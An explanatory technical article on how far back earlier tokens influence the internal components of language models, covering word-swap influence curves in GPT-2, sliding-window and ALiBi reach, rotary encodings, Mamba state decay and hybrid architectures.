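# How far back language model components are influenced by earlier tokens, and how this is measured

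## Receptive field, influence and distance in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones use the transformer, a neural network architecture in which the computation at each point in a text can use everything before it. But in trained models, a word's influence usually declines as the text continues. Researchers measure this decline to understand what the internal parts of a model compute, to compare models with the human brain, or to decide how much of a long text a system can skip.

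Suppose we run a language model on a passage of several hundred words, then change one word 300 tokens before the end and run it again. The architecture determines which numbers inside the model can differ between the two runs. How much they differ depends on training and can only be found by measurement.

### What can change inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. It then converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The smallest version of GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many published measurements use, has 12 layers and embeddings of 768 numbers. At each position, a running vector called the residual stream passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads (12 per layer in this GPT-2) bring in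 information from other positions, while feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time.

A head at position $m$ computes a query vector $q_m$, and for each position $n$ a key vector $k_n$ and a value vector $v_n$. In the notation of Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, slightly simplified, the attention weights $a_{m,n}$ and the head's output $o_m$ are

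$$a_{m,n}=\frac{\exp(q_m\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i\le m}\exp(q_m\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad o_m=\sum_{n\le m}a_{m,n}\,v_n ,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query vector. The sums stop at $m$ because of the causal mask, a rule that gives every later position a weight of zero. The weights of a head always add up to one, and a large share often falls on the first token even where that token has no bearing on the text, a pattern known as an attention sink, which *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes.

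Suppose the changed word is at position 100 and we read the model's activations at position 400. Positions 1 to 99 are the same in both runs, because the mask stops them from attending to later tokens. At position 100 the embedding differs, and so in general does everything above it. The embedding at position 400 is the same in both runs, and the change first reaches that position in the attention heads of layer 1, which receive a different key and value from position 100. The different key also shifts the attention weights on all the other tokens, because the weights must sum to one. The feed-forward neurons of layer 1 have no direct access to position 100, so they change only because the heads have altered the residual stream at position 400. From layer 2 upward, the change also arrives through the positions in between, which layer 1 has already altered. By the last layer, the vector at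 the final position can reflect the whole preceding text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this is why a model can use that one vector to score candidates for the next token.

So almost every number at position 400 above the embedding can change. Here, "component" (or "unit") means any internal part whose value researchers can read at a position: one coordinate of the residual stream, the state of a whole layer, the output of a head, a neuron, or a sparse feature. A sparse feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained tool extracts from the model.

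### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The theoretical receptive field of a component is the set of all earlier positions from which the architecture allows information to reach it. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) defines its size as the maximum distance that information could travel through the model. In a transformer with ordinary causal attention, the field covers all the preceding text from the first layer on. If the attention heads have only a short window, it grows with each layer. A component with a large theoretical field may still be little influenced by distant tokens. The paper gives the example of the LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a summary of the text forward from token to token. Its theoretical field is infinite, but in practice it has difficulty passing information over more than a few hundred tokens.

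The effective receptive field is the part of the theoretical field that measurably influences the component, under a stated method and threshold. The term comes from research on images. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) studied networks in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer below, so that a unit high in the stack depends on a wide square of the original picture. They measured a pixel's impact on a unit by the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel. Pixels in the middle of the square had far more impact than pixels at its edge, because they reach the unit by many more paths through the layers.

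Their argument is easiest to follow in one dimension, for $n$ layers in which each unit simply adds up $k$ neighbours. Tracing the derivative back through one layer spreads it over $k$ positions, and $n$ layers repeat the spreading $n$ times. With $k=2$ the result is the row of binomial coefficients $\binom{n}{t}$, which approaches a Gaussian bell curve as $n$ grows. For general $k$ the standard deviation, which Luo and colleagues take as roughly the radius of the effective field, is

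$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

The effective field thus grows with the square root of the number of layers $n$, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$, so the ratio of effective to theoretical field shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $k=3$, going from 20 layers to 80 widens the theoretical field from 41 pixels to 161, but increases the standard deviation of the effective field only from about 3.7 pixels to about 7.3.

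In simulations with two-dimensional images, Luo and colleagues counted a pixel as inside the effective field if its impact exceeded about 4.6% of the central pixel's. They found a growth exponent of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. They also examined a network trained to label the parts of street scenes. Its top units had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels, but the effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 after.

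The square-root law does not carry over to ordinary transformers, because it rests on many small local steps, and an attention head with access to the whole text can cross 300 tokens in one step. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* reports a similar result for transformers with short attention windows, whose effective field also grows more slowly than the number of layers. Training may have the opposite effect in language models. It widened the effective field in the street-scene network, whereas an untrained GPT-2 responds about equally to words at all distances and learns to respond more to nearby ones. Language-model research has kept Luo and colleagues' distinction between the two fields and their use of the derivative to measure the effective one.

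Older papers define "effective receptive field" in different ways. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the term for the whole area of the image that could influence a neuron, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical field.

### Receptive windows in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar concept. A neuron in the visual system has a spatial receptive field, the region of the scene to which it responds. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) used a counterpart in time, the temporal receptive window. For a patch of cortex, this is the length of time before a response during which incoming information may affect that response.

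To map these windows, the researchers played a seven-minute spoken story to people in a brain scanner. The listeners heard the story intact, backward, and in three scrambled versions, which shuffled its 608 word-length segments (0.7 seconds long on average), its 69 sentences (7.7 seconds) or its 11 paragraphs (38.1 seconds). For each small volume of brain tissue, the researchers computed how closely one listener's activity followed that of the others. An area that depends only on the current sound should respond consistently whatever the order, and early auditory cortex did. Areas further along the temporal lobe responded consistently only when words or sentences were intact, some parietal and frontal areas only when whole paragraphs were intact, and the medial prefrontal cortex only to the full story.

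The resemblance to a stack of layers is clear, but scrambling measures the influence of context differently from the thought experiment in which one word is changed. Scrambling disturbs all of the earlier context at once, and agreement between listeners is an indirect sign that a response has survived. In a language model, an experimenter can change one word, hold everything else fixed, and measure the effect on each component directly.

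### The influence curve

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, made that experiment into a general procedure. Let $a_i[j]$ be the value of a component at position $j$ of text $i$, and $a_i^{k*}[j]$ its value after a swap of the word at position $k$. The influence curve, which they call an integration window, is the average absolute change at distance $\Delta$ from the swapped word:

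$$\theta(\Delta)=\frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|a_i[k+\Delta]-a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\bigr| ,$$

with $I$ texts and $K$ swaps in each. Components differ in scale, so the authors divide the curve by $\theta(0)$, the change at the position of the swapped word itself, where they always found the maximum.

The medians that Skrill and Norman-Haignere report for the smallest GPT-2 imply that a word 300 words back changes a typical component in the last layers by roughly 1.5% of the change at distance zero, and one in the early layers by about 0.03%. These values are rough because they combine medians from different layers. They are also averages, so a few unusual words or components could have a much larger effect.

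The height of such curves at distance zero and a possible rise at the far end come from the architecture rather than the language. The residual stream carries a token's own embedding upward without passing it through attention. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyses an idealised transformer with $H$ layers, in which each layer takes a share $\alpha$ of its output from attention and the rest from the residual stream. It derives an isolated spike of size $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the current token, separate from the smooth curve over all the others. For the far end, *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) measured influence by gradients on Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, in models including Falcon-RW-7B, and found peaks at both the most recent tokens and the very first ones. A curve that depends only on $\Delta$ averages over where in the text the earlier word stood, so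 it may hide a special role of the opening token.

### Direct reach, total reach and forward reach

"How far back a head looks" can mean either the distances at which its own attention weights $a_{m,n}$ are large or the total reach of its output through all the layers below. For example, a head in layer 10 that puts all its weight on the previous token has a direct reach of one position. But the vector it copies from that position already contains information from earlier tokens, added by nine layers of attention, so a word 300 tokens back can still change the head's output. The two kinds of reach coincide only in layer 1, where each key and value comes from a single token.

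Image networks have the same gap. Le and Borji describe a network for estimating human poses in which a unit in the eleventh layer takes its input from a patch 11 units wide in the layer below. That patch covers 400 pixels when traced back to the original image.

Le and Borji also name the projective field, which is the set of neurons that receive a given neuron's output. The matching question for language models is how far forward a component's output at one position still matters. *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity* (2025) tested this on the first 2,048 tokens of 1,024 Wikipedia articles by skipping part of the attention computation at positions 512 to 1,024, then comparing prediction quality just after those positions with quality near the end of the text. According to the paper, some blocks of attention with substantial scores affect predictions only over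 a short distance, such as the next 128 tokens. Because this result concerns predictions, internal components at later positions may still be affected.

### From a curve to a single number

Researchers seldom plot a curve for every component, and instead summarize each curve with one number. The half-height distance is the distance at which influence has fallen to half its value at distance zero. The 90% mass distance is the distance within which 90% of the summed influence lies. Chi and colleagues use a stricter version for gradients, the number of most recent tokens that account for 99% of the total. Researchers may also report the decay exponent $a$ if the curve follows a power law, $\theta(\Delta)\propto(\Delta+1)^{-a}$, or the rate $b$ if it decays exponentially, $\theta(\Delta)\propto e^{-b\Delta}$.

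These numbers can disagree wildly about the same component. Take two idealised curves, both with a half-height distance of 3 tokens:

| Shape of the curve | Half-height distance | 90% mass distance, 600-token context | 90% mass distance, 2,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $b=0.23$ | 3 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Power law, $a=0.5$ | 3 | about 490 | about 1,630 |

Nearly all of the exponential curve's influence falls within ten tokens. The power-law curve looks the same at half height, but its tail is so long that its sum never converges, and the 90% mass distance keeps growing with the length of the text tested. An exponent of 0.5 is plausible, since Skrill and Norman-Haignere found a median of 0.51 for the power-law part of the curve in the last layer of GPT-2. A mass distance is therefore hard to interpret without the tested context length. The half-height distance also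 has a weakness, because it depends on the spike at distance zero. If the spike is more than twice as high as the rest of the curve, the half-height distance is one token or less, even for a component that responds equally to all earlier tokens.

The choice of method matters at least as much as the choice of number. Swapping a word, or taking a derivative, tests whether a component changes when an earlier token changes. Cutting off the distant text and scoring the predictions tests whether the model needs that text to predict well. Attention weights show where a head attends, which can differ from what influences it. The standard example is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but has little influence through its content. A model can also need distant text for only a few predictions but depend on it heavily for those. When Hutchins and colleagues ran their recurrent model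 on books and erased its carried-over memory every 4,096 tokens, the predictions that worsened most were mostly of proper names, most of which had not appeared since the last erasure.

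## How far the architecture lets information travel

A model's design sets an upper limit on reach before training starts. Full causal attention sets the loosest limit, because every earlier token is one attention step away in every layer. But each head compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, and the model has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory. Designs that need less compute or memory usually shorten the reach of a single layer, then depend on depth or on a memory carried forward from earlier text to cover longer distances.

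### Sliding windows

In sliding-window attention, a head can attend only to the last $W$ positions, counting its own. Raschka, in *sliding window attention*, explains that one such layer cannot retrieve a token outside its window, but that stacking layers lets information arrive from further back. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a window of three tokens and two layers. In such a network, position 10 in the second layer receives information from positions 8, 9 and 10 in the first, and position 8 in the first layer receives information from tokens 6, 7 and 8, so token 6 is the earliest that can influence position 10. Each layer adds $W-1$ positions, so $L$ layers reach back $L(W-1)$ positions, or about $WL$.

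Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, according to ZeroEntropy's *Sliding-Window Attention*. Information can therefore travel at most about 131,000 tokens. Only one route reaches a token that far back, by taking the longest possible step in every layer, while a great many routes reach closer tokens.

A toy model shows how little of the limit such a network might use. Suppose every layer spreads its attention evenly over the window and passes on nothing else. Each layer then moves information forward by a random step of 0 to 4,095 positions, 2,047.5 on average, so 32 layers move it by about 65,500 on average. The standard deviation of the total is $W\sqrt{L/12}$, or about 6,700. Nearly all the influence on a position would come from text between 52,000 and 79,000 tokens back and almost none from the last few sentences, which is not how any working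 language model behaves.

The toy model lacks a residual stream. Let the residual supply a share $r=0.95$ of each layer's output and attention the other 5%. The mean distance becomes

$$\bar\Delta=L(1-r)\,\frac{W-1}{2}=32\times0.05\times2047.5\approx3{,}300 ,$$

which is less than one window. Influence now takes an average of only 1.6 attention steps on its way through the 32 layers. About 19% of it never leaves its own position, about a third comes from more than one window back, and less than 1% comes from more than three windows back.

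Guangxuan Xiao, who completed a doctorate at MIT in 2025, analysed the same kind of network. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises his conclusion: the effective field is on the order of $W$, whatever the number of layers. Ericsson (2025), in *what i've been reading*, retraces the argument. Each attention step multiplies influence by $1-r$, and crossing a distance $\Delta$ takes at least $\Delta/W$ steps, so influence should fall at least as fast as $(1-r)^{\Delta/W}$. If we ignore influence below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the effective reach is

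$$D_{\text{eff}}=W\,\frac{|\ln\varepsilon|}{|\ln(1-r)|} .$$

With a threshold of 1%, this gives about 1.5 windows for $r=0.95$, or 6,300 tokens in the Mistral example, and 2 windows for $r=0.9$.

The formula and the toy calculation give roughly the same result at 32 layers, but they differ in how reach depends on depth. Xiao's formula does not include the number of layers, while the mean distance in the toy model grows in proportion to it and would reach eight windows at 320 layers. The formula accounts for the loss of influence along a single route with $k$ attention steps, but those steps can occur in any $k$ of the $L$ layers, which gives 496 choices for two steps in 32 layers. The full share of influence that takes exactly $k$ steps is $\binom{L}{k}(1-r)^k r^{L-k}$, which does depend on $L$. Under these assumptions, extra layers extend reach, but slowly.

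Ericsson also gives an effective range of about $0.29\,W\sqrt{L}$ for the network without a residual stream. This is the toy model's standard deviation, and it resembles the square-root law for image networks. But an image unit receives input from both sides, so its standard deviation measures distance from the centre. In a causal language model, every step goes backward, so the standard deviation only measures how widely the influence spreads around its mean distance, which grows in proportion to $L$.

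In measurements, trained models reach further back than Xiao's formula predicts. Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with various window sizes on texts of 512 tokens, then computed gradients at position 2,048. With a window of 100, the theoretical limit is 1,200 tokens, but the most recent 512 accounted for over 99% of the total gradient. Windows of 120, 160 and 320 gave effective fields of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens. These fields span five to six windows, compared with one and a half under Xiao's formula with a 95% residual share. The toy model would need an attention share of around half to match these results.

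The comparison is rough, since the three models with wider windows predicted poorly on texts longer than those they were trained on, which may have distorted their gradients. The 5% share and evenly spread attention are also assumptions. A trained head can put most of its weight on one token at the far edge of its window and carry that token's content a full window in one step. *MSWA* (2025) argues for varying the window across heads and layers, because context matters at different scales and shallow layers may work more locally.

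### Position encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position, and some ways of doing so also restrict reach. ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score before the scores become weights:

$$\text{score}_{m,n}=\frac{q_m\cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}-\lambda\,(m-n) .$$

Because the weights are exponentials of the scores, the penalty multiplies the weight at distance $\Delta$ by $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. Each head has its own slope $\lambda$, and in a model with eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the head with the gentlest slope, the weight falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 256 tokens, so a token 512 positions back receives 14% of the weight of an equally relevant neighbour, and one 2,048 positions back receives 0.03%. In the head with the steepest slope,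 a token ten positions back receives less than 1%.

ALiBi is a softer limit than a window. A distant token can still receive attention if its key matches the query well enough to offset the penalty. At a distance of 2,048 tokens and a slope of 1/256, its score has to be 8 points higher. Information can also travel in several steps through the layers. Still, Chi and colleagues conclude that steep slopes work much like a narrow window, and their gradient measurements of ALiBi models support the comparison.

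Rotary encodings, which many current open models use, do not subtract anything. They split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query and a key at distance $\Delta$ is then, up to scaling,

$$\sum_i |q^{(i)}|\,|k^{(i)}|\cos(\theta_i\Delta+\varphi_i),\qquad \theta_i=10000^{-2i/d_h} ,$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. Position enters this score only through the distance $\Delta$, so moving both tokens 100 positions along leaves it unchanged, provided that the query and key vectors stay the same.

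Whether the score falls with distance depends on the angles $\varphi_i$, which come from training. If the query and key point in the same direction, all the $\varphi_i$ are zero. The cosines are then all at their maximum at $\Delta=0$ and drift out of step as $\Delta$ grows, so their sum declines, though unevenly. Chi and colleagues examined the same sum of cosines in an older encoding and found that it falls roughly with the logarithm of distance. But other angles can put the maximum at any chosen distance. Some pairs also rotate very slowly. With $d_h=128$, the slowest pair turns by only 13 degrees over 2,000 tokens, so its contribution for two aligned vectors drops by less than 3%. A head that depends on such pairs can attend to distant and nearby tokens almost equally. Rotary encodings therefore guarantee no bound on the receptive field, as Chi and colleagues also point out, and any preference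 for recent text in models that use them is learned.

### Reach through a decaying state

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a memory of fixed size, the state, which each layer updates at every token. For one channel of a layer, with input $x_t$, state $h_t$ and output $y_t$, the update is

$$h_t=e^{A\tau_t}h_{t-1}+\tau_tB_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t .$$

Mamba computes the step size $\tau_t$ and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, while $A$ is a negative number learned in training for each coordinate of the state. A token with a step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. A large step size writes the token into the state and erases part of what was there.

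Unrolling the recurrence gives the weight of token $j$ in the output at a later position $i$:

$$w_{i,j}=C_i\,\exp\!\Bigl(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\tau_k\Bigr)\tau_jB_j .$$

The exponential never reaches zero, so the theoretical receptive field has no limit. The effective field depends on the sum of the step sizes between the earlier token and the current one. With $A=-1$, a token's weight halves about every 690 tokens if the step sizes are 0.001, and about every seven if they are 0.1. Earlier tokens therefore lose little weight over a long stretch of text that the layer treats as unimportant by giving it small step sizes.

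Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, used these weights to measure how far back a layer's output draws on the text. For a text of $N$ tokens, their Mamba Mean Distance is the average distance from the last token, weighted by the size of $w_{N,j}$:

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le N}|w_{N,j}|\,(N-j)}{\sum_{j\le N}|w_{N,j}|} .$$

They trained models with 80 million parameters on texts of several lengths and averaged this distance over all layers and channels on 100 test examples. The distance grew with the length of the test texts, but much more slowly, so the models used a smaller share of their context as texts got longer. Because the measure describes one layer's recurrence at a time, it captures only that layer's direct reach and leaves out information that lower layers have already moved.

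In Mamba-130M, layers differed a lot in how far back they reached. Layers 16 and 17 reached furthest. Their summed step sizes stayed small on texts of the training length but rose steeply on longer ones, which erased the information from early tokens. Most other layers had large sums even at the training length and drew mainly on nearby tokens. *LongMamba* (2025) found the same division between channels within layers. Some channels are local, while others cover all of a training-length text but not all of a 16,000-token text.

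Ben-Kish and colleagues conclude that training length determines the effective field, but their own retrieval test suggests a looser connection. Mamba-130M was trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, then tested on finding a five-digit code hidden in longer texts. It succeeded every time up to 8,000 tokens and 80% of the time at 16,000, but never at 32,000. Pythia-160M, a transformer with full attention, already failed at 4,000, although it could attend to every token.

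The researchers then tried to fix the model by discarding the tokens with the smallest step sizes before they reached the long-range layers. Mamba-130M, trained with this filter, found the code in texts of 128,000 tokens. A variant that kept a fixed half of the tokens at each layer worked only up to 32,000. At that length, layer 17 received about 1,000 tokens, compared with 65 in training, and Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute the variant's lower limit to the limited effective field. But on long texts the variant also kept more irrelevant tokens than the main filter did, so the comparison cannot show whether the main filter helped by preventing excessive decay or by removing distractions.

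A second measure adds up a token's effect over all later positions. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, define an influence score for token $k$ in a layer,

$$\text{score}(k)=\sum_{j\ge k}\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_k}\right\rVert ,$$

and computed it for Mamba-130M and two models with 2.8 billion parameters. The average score in the last third of the layers was 11.4 times that in the first third for the small model, and 6.7 and 6.3 times for the larger ones. Mabrok and Zafari take this as support for the idea that Mamba builds up long-range dependencies gradually over its layers.

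The scores give only weak support to that idea. Each score is a sum over later positions, so a strong effect on the next two tokens can produce the same score as a faint effect on the next hundred. The prompts were also short, mostly a single sentence, followed by 30 generated tokens. Unlike the influence curves of Skrill and Norman-Haignere, the score is not relative to the effect at distance zero, so comparisons between layers also depend on how large the numbers in each layer are. The score is also problematic as evidence about position, because early tokens have more later positions to add up. The abstract reports a strong recency bias, but in the results section the early prompt tokens have more influence than the generated ones.

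### Mixing short and long reach

The Block-Recurrent Transformer of Hutchins and colleagues combines windows with a recurrent state. It has 12 layers with windows of 512 tokens, so stacking alone would give it a limit of about 6,100. Layer 10 also maintains 512 state vectors, which it updates once per block of 512 tokens. In the version that predicted best overall, each coordinate $c$ of the state changes according to

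$$c\leftarrow g\,c+(1-g)\,z ,$$

where $z$ is the new content and $g$ a constant learned in training. This is exponential decay, but per block instead of per token. Sixty thousand tokens make up only 117 blocks, so a coordinate with $g=0.99$ keeps about 31% of its original content over that distance. Applied at every token, the same gate would leave nothing measurable.

The model recalled a book's title and author over more than 60,000 tokens. The state vectors also attend to one another at each update, so the model may have renewed this information along the way. Hutchins and colleagues compared the model with a window-only transformer on five books and picked the four words per book where its advantage was greatest. In 19 of those 20 cases, the word did not occur in the attention window. Most were again proper names, so the test shows that the state can carry specific words over long distances,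 but it is little evidence about more complex information.

Other designs put full-attention layers between the windowed ones. From the first such layer upward, the theoretical field covers the whole text. In the toy model with a 5% attention share, one full-attention layer adds about 3,300 tokens to the mean distance for a token at position 131,000, as much as all 32 windowed layers together. But it spreads this influence over 131,000 tokens, so each token's share is tiny unless the heads are selective. Ericsson gives the same reason for mixing the two kinds of layer, which is that full attention avoids the repeated losses of passing information from window to window.

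Raschka lists Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two open model families from 2025, among the models that mix local and global layers. He reports that a careful mix saves a lot of computation with a small loss of quality. The table compares several designs.

| Model | Short-range layers | Path for longer distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Windows of 4,096 tokens | Stacked windows only |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 | Sliding windows | Full-attention layers |
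| Block-Recurrent Transformer | Windows of 512 tokens | One recurrent layer |
| Griffin | Local attention | Recurrent layers |
| SWAX | Sliding windows | Recurrent xLSTM layers |
| Jamba | None with a fixed window | Mamba and full-attention layers |

A wider window does not necessarily give such a mixed model a longer effective reach. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* introduces SWAX and reports that larger windows did not improve the model's performance on long texts. With a short window, the model could rely less on attention during training and learned to make better use of its recurrent memory. Hutchins and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this problem in some training runs, where their model learned not to use its recurrent state at all and never recovered.

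## Swapping one word and recording which units change

Skrill and Norman-Haignere applied their word-swap procedure to the smallest GPT-2 to measure influence within the architecture's limits. The procedure only requires running the model on a chosen text and reading the values of its units. Because it uses neither gradients nor attention weights, it also works on recurrent networks and, in principle, on recordings from the brain.

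### The procedure

The texts were sequences of 600 words from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed all punctuation and capital letters, and left out sequences with non-alphabetical characters. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on the original text and record the value of every unit at every position.
2. Hide one word and use a second model, BigBird-RoBERTa, to find the five most probable words for the gap, leaving out the original. Put one of these in the gap.
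3. Run GPT-2 on the changed text and record the same values.
4. At the swapped word and every later position, take the absolute difference between the two runs, separately for each unit.
5. Repeat this for many words and texts, average the differences by distance, and divide the averages by the value at distance zero.

The result is the normalised influence curve of the unit, $\theta_{\text{norm}}(\Delta)=\theta(\Delta)/\theta(0)$.

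BigBird-RoBERTa fills a gap by using the words on both sides of it, so its suggestions also tend to fit the text that follows. "The judge read the letter" might become "the lawyer read the letter", and the next few sentences would probably still make sense. A random replacement such as "the seven read the letter" would leave an error in the text.

Swapping the word at position 100 of a 600-word text produces a reading for every unit at each distance from 0 to 500, and GPT-2 has 768 units in each of its 12 layers. Readings at long distances come from fewer swaps, because only the first 100 words have another word 500 positions after them. The averaging also comes before the division, so a swap that changes a unit by 2.0 at the swapped word can weigh twenty times as much in the final curve as one that changes it by 0.1.

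### An exponential plus a power law

Skrill and Norman-Haignere fitted seven kinds of formula to the curves and tested each on data that they had not used for fitting. In every layer, the best was a weighted sum of a power law and an exponential:

$$\theta_{\text{norm}}(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta} .$$

The weight $c$ is the power law's share of the curve at distance zero. Higher values of the exponents $a$ and $b$ make the two parts fall faster. A sum of two exponentials, which has the same number of free parameters, fitted less well.

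All three parameters changed with depth in GPT-2. The table gives medians over the units of a layer.

| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, weight of the power law | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| $a$, power-law exponent | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| $b$, exponential rate | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

With the layer 2 value of $b$, the exponential part loses almost 99% of its height within one word, so it looks much like the isolated spike that the residual stream produces at distance zero. With the layer 6 value, it halves with each word, so less than 0.1% is left after ten words. In both layers, nearly all influence beyond a dozen words therefore comes from the power law. At a distance of 100 words, a power law with exponent $a = 1.022$ has fallen to 0.9% of its starting height, while one with $a = 0.512$ has fallen only to 9%.

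A part with a small weight can therefore dominate the total. Skrill and Norman-Haignere report that in the last layer the power law contributes 20 times as much as the exponential to the sum over all distances, although its weight $c$ is only around 0.25 in the later layers.

The fit is also least certain in the tail. It minimises squared error, which gives little weight to the small misses that occur where the curve is low. If the true influence at distance 300 is 0.014 and the fitted curve gives 0.007, the squared error is about one-fiftieth of that from a miss of 0.05 at distance 1. The several hundred distant positions together still affect the fit, but a good overall score does not guarantee an accurate curve at any particular long distance.

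### LLaMA, RoBERTa and an untrained GPT-2

Skrill and Norman-Haignere repeated the experiment on LLaMA, a larger open model from Meta, but did not state which size they used. The same formula fitted best in every layer, and influence again reached further in later layers. But in LLaMA the increase came mainly from a rise in $c$, while $a$ and $b$ changed less. Longer reach in later layers can therefore have different causes in different models, and the GPT-2 exponents may not apply to other models.

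The same test was also run on RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words. It has no causal mask, so a swapped word affects the positions before it as well as after it. Its curves were symmetric, and with the two sides combined, the parameters changed across layers in much the same way as in GPT-2, so the trend does not depend on reading in one direction.

In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, by contrast, the curve was flat in every layer from distance 1 onward, so swapping a word far back changed a unit about as much as swapping the previous word. Only the value at distance zero was higher, probably because of the residual stream. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured a decline in untrained models of two other families, though it was slower than after training, so a flat curve may depend on the measurement method.

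### A worked example

An example curve with $c=0.25$, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.7$ is close to the GPT-2 medians for the middle and later layers, but it does not describe any particular unit.

| Distance | Power-law part | Exponential part | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
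| 100 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

The curve falls below one half between distances 1 and 2, so its half-height distance is under 2 tokens. By that measure, the unit depends on little more than the current and previous tokens. But from distance 3 onward, the power law is the larger part of the curve, and it declines so slowly that distant tokens together have a lot of influence. In a 600-token test, the ten nearest positions account for only about a fifth of the total influence, and the 90% mass distance is about 475 tokens. Extending the same curve to 6,000 tokens raises the 90% mass distance to about 4,800.

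The unit is the same in both cases, but the sum of its power-law part never converges, as in the earlier comparison of two idealised curves. For $a<1$, the sum of $(\Delta+1)^{-a}$ over the first $N$ positions is roughly

$$\frac{N^{1-a}}{1-a} .$$

The distance $D$ that holds 90% of it satisfies $(D/N)^{1-a}=0.9$, so

$$D=0.9^{\,1/(1-a)}\,N .$$

For $a=0.5$, this is 81% of the tested length, whatever that length is. The exponential part lowers the result slightly in short tests, so the 600-token figure is 475 rather than 486.

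An exponent above 1 makes the sum finite, but this helps only if the exponent is well above 1. A pure power law with exponent 2 has a 90% mass distance of about 6 tokens. With exponent 1.022, the GPT-2 median in layer 3, the distance is more than $10^{45}$ tokens, so the result of any real test would again depend on the length of the text.

Comparisons between the two parts of the curve also depend on the length of the text. In the worked example, the power law contributes 8 times as much as the exponential over 600 tokens and 26 times as much over 6,000. The 20-fold figure for the last layer of GPT-2 applies to texts of 600 words. The influence at fixed distances, such as 0.08 at 10 tokens and 0.025 at 100, does not depend on text length.

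It is also uncertain whether the power law continues beyond the distances tested. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens, so the 6,000-token figure is an extrapolation. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves an upper limit for a fixed transformer. If two texts differ in one token, their states at a later position $j$ in layer $\ell$ differ by at most

$$C_\ell\,\frac{(\ln j)^{\ell-1}}{j} ,$$

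where the constant $C_\ell$ depends on the model and not on the text. This limit eventually falls faster than any power law with exponent 0.5, so such a power law cannot continue forever. But in layer 12 the logarithm is raised to the eleventh power, and the limit falls more slowly than $j^{-0.5}$ until $j$ reaches about 3.6 billion. The proof therefore has no practical bearing on a curve measured over 600 words. Nor does it guarantee a fixed mass distance, because the sum of $(\ln j)^{11}/j$ is also infinite. The limit also depends on the position $j$ and not on the distance from the changed token, which is another reason why averaging by distance can hide differences.

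### One-word changes in Pythia and Qwen

In an unreviewed preprint, Xiang made a similar measurement on newer models, using several sizes of Pythia, an open family with published training checkpoints, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Xiang copied each of 100 Wikipedia sentences with one word replaced, then followed both versions with the same eight passages of human-written text. Because the continuation is identical in the two runs, any difference in the residual stream there must come from the changed word. The measurements extended to 1,024 tokens after the sentence in Pythia and 2,048 in Qwen2.5.

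Xiang also compared prompts that differed in other ways (paraphrases, French translations and unrelated sentences), and fitted the decline with a power law that had no exponential part. This table gives the exponents for the last layer measured in each trained model, with the GPT-2 value for comparison. The Pythia and Qwen2.5 values are averages over the four kinds of prompt.

| Model | Layer | Power-law exponent | Source |
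|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 12 | 0.51 | Skrill and Norman-Haignere |
| Pythia-160m | 11 | 0.66 | Xiang |
| Pythia-1b | 15 | 0.58 | Xiang |
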